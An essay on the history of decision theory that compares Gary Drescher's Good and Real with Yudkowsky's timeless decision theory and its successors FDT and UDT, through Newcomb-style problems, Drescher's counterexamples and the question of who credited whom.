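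Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a variant of Newcomb's problem by the science writer Martin Gardner. The box contains a large number, and you win $1 million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if it expected you to take one box. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agreed, but held that we can't change our own decisions either, since each decision only ever has one value, and yet we still make them. For decisions to be pointless, he argued, hidden machinery would have to force events back to a fixed plot whatever anyone decided, as if an alien author were re-enacting a novel with living players. Physics may fix everything that happens in our world, but it does so partly through what people decide.

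This removes one argument for taking both boxes, that you cannot change what is in them. But a causal decision theorist can drop that argument and still say that taking one box has no causal influence on the money. Drescher relies on the would-be-if relation to answer this objection, and Yudkowsky relies on the logical node.

### Where they part

| | Drescher's book and talk | TDT |
|---|---|---|
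| Kind of theory | A modified evidentialism | Causal, with computations among the causes |
| What you suppose | That a physical agent acts differently | That an abstract computation has a different result |
| How you find what would follow | Informally, case by case | By surgery on a graph |
| What is missing | A theory of the would-be-if relation | A method for finding the graph |

Yudkowsky accepted the word "causal" for TDT in the sense that the theory uses causal language. Calling TDT causal rather than evidential makes little difference in Newcomb's problem, where TDT and EDT give the same numbers. The distinction matters in the gum case, where the arrows in TDT's graph show why your choice gives you no reason to revise your estimate of which genes you have. Drescher's relation needs to make the same distinction, but he had no general rule for making it.

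The difference in starting point is partly one of presentation. Drescher showed how to restate TDT in terms of a physical agent. In his version, the consequences of an action are whatever follows causally from the result of your computation, everywhere that something approximately carries it out. He thought the two versions were equivalent but preferred his own because he did not want to begin by identifying himself with a computation he might share with others. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, he and Yudkowsky might share a decision computation at some level of abstraction, but Drescher wants points for Drescher, and the shared computation is neutral between their scores. He preferred to reason that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too.

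TDT's supposition is also stranger than Drescher's. Drescher asks you to suppose that your hand stays down and that the past was different in whatever way this requires, both of which are physically possible. In TDT, you suppose that a fixed computation has a result other than its actual one, which is as impossible as 123 × 456 having a different product. Yudkowsky conceded that an agent using TDT imagines an impossible world for every option except the one it will take. He replied that the agent does not yet know which worlds are impossible, whereas a causal decision theorist knowingly imagines that one computation gives two results.

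That reply explains how the agent can start reasoning, but not what rules it should follow. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised this problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*, as an objection to functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017. In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. If you suppose that FDT recommends two boxes when it actually recommends one, you can derive that the opaque box is empty, and equally that it holds a million dollars. Schwarz asked why the theory doesn't have you suppose only that you are the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. That would bring FDT closer to Drescher.

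TDT's main advance on Drescher's informal relation is that it specifies a calculation once you have a graph. But Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general method for drawing graphs in which computations depend on, resemble or reason about one another without running one another. He called his arrow from a computation to an approximate prediction "somewhat ad-hoc", and thought causal graphs were poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematical proofs. In the 2010 paper, he also put off giving the full formal algorithm because he wanted to add further steps. And as *Decision theory* points out, Pearl's method does not tell you which node to operate on when you represent an agent's options. The calculator argument strongly supports putting a logical node in the graph, but the case for operating on that node rather than on the physical act depends more on the verdicts that follow.

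### Does doing better show that a choice is rational?

Both men defend those verdicts by appealing to results. In his talk, Drescher said that a successful theory should not leave us "lamenting our own rationality". Yudkowsky likewise held that a rational agent should never have to wish it were less rational.

Schwarz thinks people are sometimes better off being irrational, and that this doesn't count against a theory of rational choice. In one of his examples, a man can stop a blackmailer from revealing a ruinous secret by making a single payment of $1. FDT advises him to refuse, because blackmailers who reliably foresee a refusal leave people alone. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the man is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can settle this clash of intuitions from neutral premises, so he turns to the claim that followers of FDT do better.

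Followers of FDT come out ahead only if you count how often they end up in each situation. Among people who are already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do far better, and among people who can see a million dollars in a transparent box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. Schwarz grants that it makes sense for an engineer designing an agent to count how often it would end up in each situation. But the best design depends on the environment, because someone might reward followers of CDT and punish followers of FDT. The engineer could also do without a new decision theory by building an agent that uses CDT but cooperates with its twin because it cares about other people, or refuses to pay blackmailers because it is too proud.

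Yudkowsky had already narrowed his claim for TDT to exclude the hostile environment. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he claims success only for problems in which your payoff depends on the type of decision you make and not on the algorithm you use to reach it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but a problem in which someone punishes people for using a particular theory does not.

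The restriction excludes more than contrived punishments. In the discussion of the outline, Wei Dai, who had recently proposed updateless decision theory, described a tournament in which you submit a program to join two others that run TDT. Two of the three then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. A TDT program has an even chance of facing another TDT program, so its expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. If you submit a CDT program and it is picked, it defects and gets 6, while a TDT program would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that the example fell outside his class of problems because the other programs respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs, not just to what it decides. But players who respond to one another's reasoning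 are common in game theory, so this is a substantial limit on the claim that rational agents win.

Blackmail and the transparent boxes still belong to the class, and the dispute over what to compare remains for both. Drescher's point that you, unlike the student in the rigged exam, know the rule before you choose helps somewhat, and is most persuasive when the box is closed. When you can already see the money, a causal decision theorist will say that knowing the rule no longer matters, because the rule has already been applied. She evaluates the act given the agent's current situation, while Drescher and Yudkowsky evaluate it as part of what put the agent in that situation.

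Another of Yudkowsky's arguments concerns the accuracy of a causal decision theorist's predictions. Suppose a causal decision theorist has seen the opaque box full in 63 games out of 100 and believes that his own choice has no bearing on it. He is then offered a third button, which takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full. He values the bet at 0.63 × $500 = $315, so he presses the button. The predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and he loses his $100. He can avoid the loss by first predicting his own choice and concluding that the box is empty. But if he then took only that box out of curiosity, he would find a million dollars in it. A follower of TDT who tried the other option would find what she had predicted. The causal decision theorist can reply that he predicted the result of taking one box with its contents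 held fixed, and that his experiment did not hold them fixed.

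## What did Yudkowsky credit to Drescher, and how did Drescher respond?

By the summer of 2009, Drescher and Yudkowsky were discussing each other's ideas in public. Most of the dates below come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2002 | Hal Finney posts ideas to a mailing list that Wei Dai later describes as close to some of those behind TDT |
| 29 March 2006 | Wei Dai emails a mailing list an early form of updateless decision theory (UDT) |
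| 5 May 2006 | MIT Press publishes *Good and Real* |
| 30 May 2007 | Kenny Easwaran blogs about Joshua Von Korff's decision procedure |
| 31 January 2008 | Yudkowsky writes that he has worked out a theory but shelved the write-up |
| 19 March 2009 | Vladimir Nesov posts the counterfactual mugging |
| July 2009 | Yudkowsky lists problems that TDT cannot solve and praises *Good and Real* |
| 13 August 2009 | Wei Dai posts UDT on LessWrong |
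| 19 August 2009 | Yudkowsky posts the outline of TDT |
| 20 August 2009 | Drescher proposes metacircular decision theory (MCDT) |
| 4 February 2010 | Drescher posts an objection to TDT |
| April 2010 | Drescher proposes the problem "agent simulates predictor" |
| 2010 | The Singularity Institute publishes Yudkowsky's paper |
| October 2017 | Yudkowsky and Soares release their paper on functional decision theory (FDT) |

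Nobody seems to have published when Yudkowsky devised TDT or when he first read *Good and Real*. His 2008 post shows that he had a theory by that January, about twenty months after the book came out. He could have read the book during those months, or had the theory before the book appeared. The 2010 paper cites works from 2007, so he was still writing or revising it after Drescher's book came out, but this doesn't show when he had the central idea.

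Other people were also working along these lines. An agent following Von Korff's procedure takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky wanted this combination of answers, and the procedure appeared on a philosopher's blog two years before he published his outline.

### A dilemma credited to the book by mistake

In his July 2009 post, Yudkowsky said that TDT already handled Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Parfit's Hitchhiker. He then turned to problems for which he had no general theory. He wrote that he got one of them from Drescher's "marvelous" book.

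In this problem, Omega, a powerful and truthful predictor, tells you that it has flipped a fair coin. The coin landed heads, and Omega asks you for $1,000. If it had landed tails, Omega would have given you $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on heads. Before the flip, you would want to be someone who pays, but once you know the result, paying gains you nothing.

Yudkowsky thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but he could not derive it. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, and carry out that decision even though he did know. He had no formal account of how a decision made in one state of knowledge could depend on the decision he would make in another.

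Yudkowsky later inserted a correction, beginning with "OOPS", to explain that Nesov had independently invented this version, the counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky described Drescher's dilemma as a related one with a transparent box. Omega fills the box only if it predicts that you would take only that box whether it looked full or empty, and Omega makes an error 1% of the time. This sounds like the dual-simulation case in section 6.3 of Drescher's book, where you may find the box empty through bad luck and Drescher still advises you to leave the $1,000.

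Given Omega's 1% error rate, following Drescher's advice earns more on average. If you would take one box whatever you saw, you get $1,000,000 in 99% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $990,000. If you would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, Omega leaves it empty in 99% of cases and you get $1,000. In the other 1%, you get $1,000,000, provided you would take one box on seeing the million. Your average is then $10,990.

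Yudkowsky's praise shows that he knew at least part of Drescher's book a month before he posted the outline of TDT. But he credited Drescher with a problem that TDT could not solve, and in the same post he described TDT as a theory he had already worked out.

Yudkowsky remained unsure who had come up with Counterfactual Mugging. After Wei Dai posted UDT, Yudkowsky congratulated him on possibly solving one of the open problems, which he called "Drescher's(?) Counterfactual Mugging". The main text of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted six days after Dai's proposal, points readers to other sources and does not name Drescher.

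### Drescher's metacircular proposal

Drescher replied to the outline the next day with a proposal. He described an agent that knows some facts about the universe and itself, can draw inferences from them, and ranks possible sets of facts by preference. It picks the action from which it can infer the set it likes best. To avoid contradictions like the one that made a poor action look as good as the best, the agent has to ignore something it knows while it considers each option, and decision theories differ in what the agent ignores.

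Under MCDT, the agent also chooses which facts to leave out when it evaluates its actions. It asks which choice would serve it best, adopts that choice, and repeats the question until the answer no longer changes what it does. Mathematicians call this stable result a fixed point. Drescher accepted that the full calculation might be impossible in practice, since the agent could approximate it. Most people who discussed reflective consistency used it to test a decision theory they already had, but Drescher wanted the process of reaching consistency to be the theory.

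Yudkowsky answered in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that the process must start with a decision theory, because the agent needs a way of calculating benefits to work out whether it would benefit from ignoring a fact. Different starting theories might lead to different fixed points, or the process might cycle.

He gave the example of an agent that starts with CDT and applies MCDT at 7 a.m. The agent sees that changing its reasoning now would affect any predictor that examines it later, so it adopts TDT for those cases. But a predictor that examined it at 6 a.m. has already made its forecast. By CDT's standards, no change the agent makes now could affect that forecast, so it keeps using CDT for such cases. If it repeats the process, it gets the same mixed rule. It therefore takes one box or two depending only on whether the predictor examined it after or before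 7 a.m. An agent that started with TDT would take one box in both cases.

Yudkowsky concluded that MCDT looked like a test of reflective consistency and not yet a complete theory. He allowed that he might not have fully understood it, or that Drescher might have specified further rules that removed the problem. He also suggested that TDT or UDT might be the fixed point a person would reach starting from common sense. He conceded that this could not be quite right, because both theories still had open problems, such as how to choose a conditional strategy when other players are choosing conditional strategies in response.

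The objection is strong because an agent can't reliably correct a mistake with a procedure that contains the same mistake. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky gives an example of a mistake that an agent can correct. Abby reasons normally unless she has exactly four options, when she picks the first in alphabetical order. Offered a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000, a 10% chance of $10 or an 8% chance of $100, she takes the 8% chance, because "eight" comes first. But if she compares her way of choosing with a single alternative, she has only two options, so she reasons normally and can see that the alternative is better. A causal decision theorist whose predictor has already left can't correct his mistake this way. He thinks it is too late to change his choice, and for the same reason too late to change his method of choosing.

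In a comment below Yudkowsky's post, Drescher accepted that MCDT had failed, calling it "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct". He congratulated Yudkowsky and judged TDT "more promising than any other decision theory I'm aware of", including his own efforts, "past and pending", though he had not yet looked closely at UDT. His past efforts presumably include the theory sketched in *Good and Real*. He did not treat TDT as a restatement of his book.

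He still wanted an answer to the question behind MCDT. He pointed out that people are probably not built to follow TDT, so they need a reason to adopt it, even if a predictor took its snapshot of them before they were persuaded. He hoped to set out each decision theory as an account of what would be true if an agent acted in a certain way, and then find a criterion for choosing among these accounts.

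### A choice about a digit of pi

In TDT, you suppose that your computation has a different result and then change everything that depends on that computation. Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it meant for one computation to depend on another. By Drescher's account, Yudkowsky replied that a computation depends on yours if you can infer something new about its result by supposing various results for yours. On 4 February 2010, Drescher posted a counterexample on LessWrong.

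He started with the transparent Newcomb problem and added a digit of pi. The predictor runs a perfect simulation to learn whether you would take one box if you saw the million. It also picks a digit of pi too far along for you to calculate, tells you its position, and works out whether it is zero, which you think is 10% likely. The predictor fills the large box if either you would take one box or the digit is zero, but not both.

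| Would you take one box on seeing the million? | Is the digit zero? | Large box |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | $1,000,000 |
| Yes | Yes | Empty |
| No | No | Empty |
| No | Yes | $1,000,000 |

If you see the million, only two rows of the table remain possible. If you take one box, the digit is not zero, and if you take both, it is. Both inferences are sound, and an onlooker could make them too, so by Yudkowsky's definition the digit depends on your computation. If you wanted the digit to be zero badly enough, under TDT you would take both boxes to make it zero.

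Drescher considered this plainly wrong, since you have a choice about the money but not about a digit of pi. People who would take one box find the million 90% of the time, compared with 10% for people who would take both. If you took both boxes, the digit would be the same, but the box would probably have been empty.

Drescher thought TDT needed to distinguish between what you can infer from your choice and what would be the case if you made it. But drawing this distinction is the original problem that such a theory is supposed to solve, so if TDT has to draw it before it can build its graph, it has assumed the answer. Drescher's own view needs the same distinction, because he holds that you can have a choice about the state of the universe a billion years ago but not about the digits of pi.

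A defender of TDT can handle the example by drawing your computation and the digit as separate causes of what is in the box. Seeing the full box then makes each of them evidence about the other, but intervening on your computation does not change the digit, so TDT gives the right answer. But whoever draws the graph must already know that the simulation depends on your choice and the digit does not. Yudkowsky had conceded in his reply to MCDT that working out the causal structure of the world is in general as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence. Drescher's example showed that a natural shortcut, using inference to decide where the arrows go, would misplace some of them.

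### Agent simulates predictor

Two months later, Drescher sent another problem to a private mailing list on decision theory. Vladimir Slepnev made the problem public in May 2011. Drescher aimed this one at UDT, which picks the best policy without first updating on what the agent observes.

In the usual story, the predictor has more computing power than the agent. Drescher reversed this. His predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent can simulate the predictor completely. The reasoning then goes as follows:

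1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out what it has predicted.
2. Having deduced the prediction, the agent gives it a probability of 1, and that probability stays at 1 whichever action the agent considers.
3. With the prediction held fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows that the agent will reason in this way, so it leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

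An agent with too little computing power to simulate the predictor could have stayed uncertain about the prediction. It could then have treated the prediction as depending on its own choice, taken one box and received the million. So the more powerful agent does worse, and would do better with a different decision theory that the predictor could recognise as one-boxing.

This is the causal decision theorist's argument, except that Drescher's agent holds the prediction fixed because it has proved what the prediction is, rather than because the prediction lies in the past. TDT may have the same problem, since its logical nodes stand for results that the agent does not yet know. In his paper, Yudkowsky describes uncertainty about computations as a way of managing our lack of logical omniscience, and adds that an agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would have no such uncertainty.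 Drescher's problem shows that an agent without complete knowledge can also lose the uncertainty it needs, if it is able to calculate the prediction.

### Credit in the papers and in conversation

Yudkowsky cites *Good and Real* near the beginning of the 2010 paper. After explaining that some philosophers find both evidential and causal decision theory unsatisfactory, he adds in a footnote that the literature contains other decision theories, and lists a 2002 work by Arntzenius, a 1997 one by Aumann, Hart and Perry, and Drescher's book. He then introduces his own approach as "a novel formal foundational treatment". In the footnote, he acknowledges Drescher's theory as an alternative to the standard ones, but not as a source for TDT.

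When Yudkowsky discusses the transparent Newcomb problem later in the paper, he takes it from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 article and does not mention Drescher. In their version, 10,000 of a million participants found $1,000,000 in the first box, and only 100 of those took the extra $1,000. Gibbard and Harper thought the other 9,900 had acted irrationally. They used the case to attack the argument that one-boxers must be rational because they end up rich, since by the same reasoning people should leave money they can see.

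Yudkowsky accepted that consequence. He argued that any agent that could rewrite itself in advance would become one that left the $1,000. He also objected to rejecting a theory because its advice seems absurd at the moment of choice. What seems absurd depends on the theory you already hold, so if you judged every new theory this way, you could never change your mind.

Gibbard and Harper published the puzzle 28 years before *Good and Real*, so Yudkowsky did not need Drescher's book to find it. But their answer was the opposite of Yudkowsky's. Drescher had already defended the answer Yudkowsky gives. Yudkowsky cites Drescher's book in the paper, but he does not mention this when he discusses the puzzle.

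Yudkowsky was warmer about the book in conversation. He appears to be the person who answered Wei Dai in the LessWrong thread about Drescher's subjunctive relation, because Dai tells that person he has followed their career since "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky wrote in the 1990s. Yudkowsky said that he had spoken to Drescher at length, and that Drescher was trying to derive "way too much 'ought' from TDT", to the point of thinking that TDT yields morality itself. He still called *Good and Real* "the reductionist book for now", meaning the best book on explaining things like minds and choices in terms of simpler physical parts.

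Dai reported in the same thread that Drescher had told him he was starting over, because he now considered both the approach in *Good and Real* and the newer metacircular decision theory (MCDT) inadequate. Drescher seemed to find UDT more promising, but was not sure it was the right approach either. Dai mentions MCDT, so the exchange must date from after August 2009, when Drescher favoured TDT and had not yet studied UDT.

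In their 2017 paper on FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that many people had explored ideas reminiscent of their theory, and named Gauthier (1994), Drescher (2006), Dai (2009), Meacham (2010), Yudkowsky (2010) and Spohn (2012). This acknowledgment comes closer than the 2010 footnote to treating Drescher as a forerunner, because it is about the similarity between his ideas and theirs. But it does not single him out, and the list also includes Yudkowsky's own paper on TDT.
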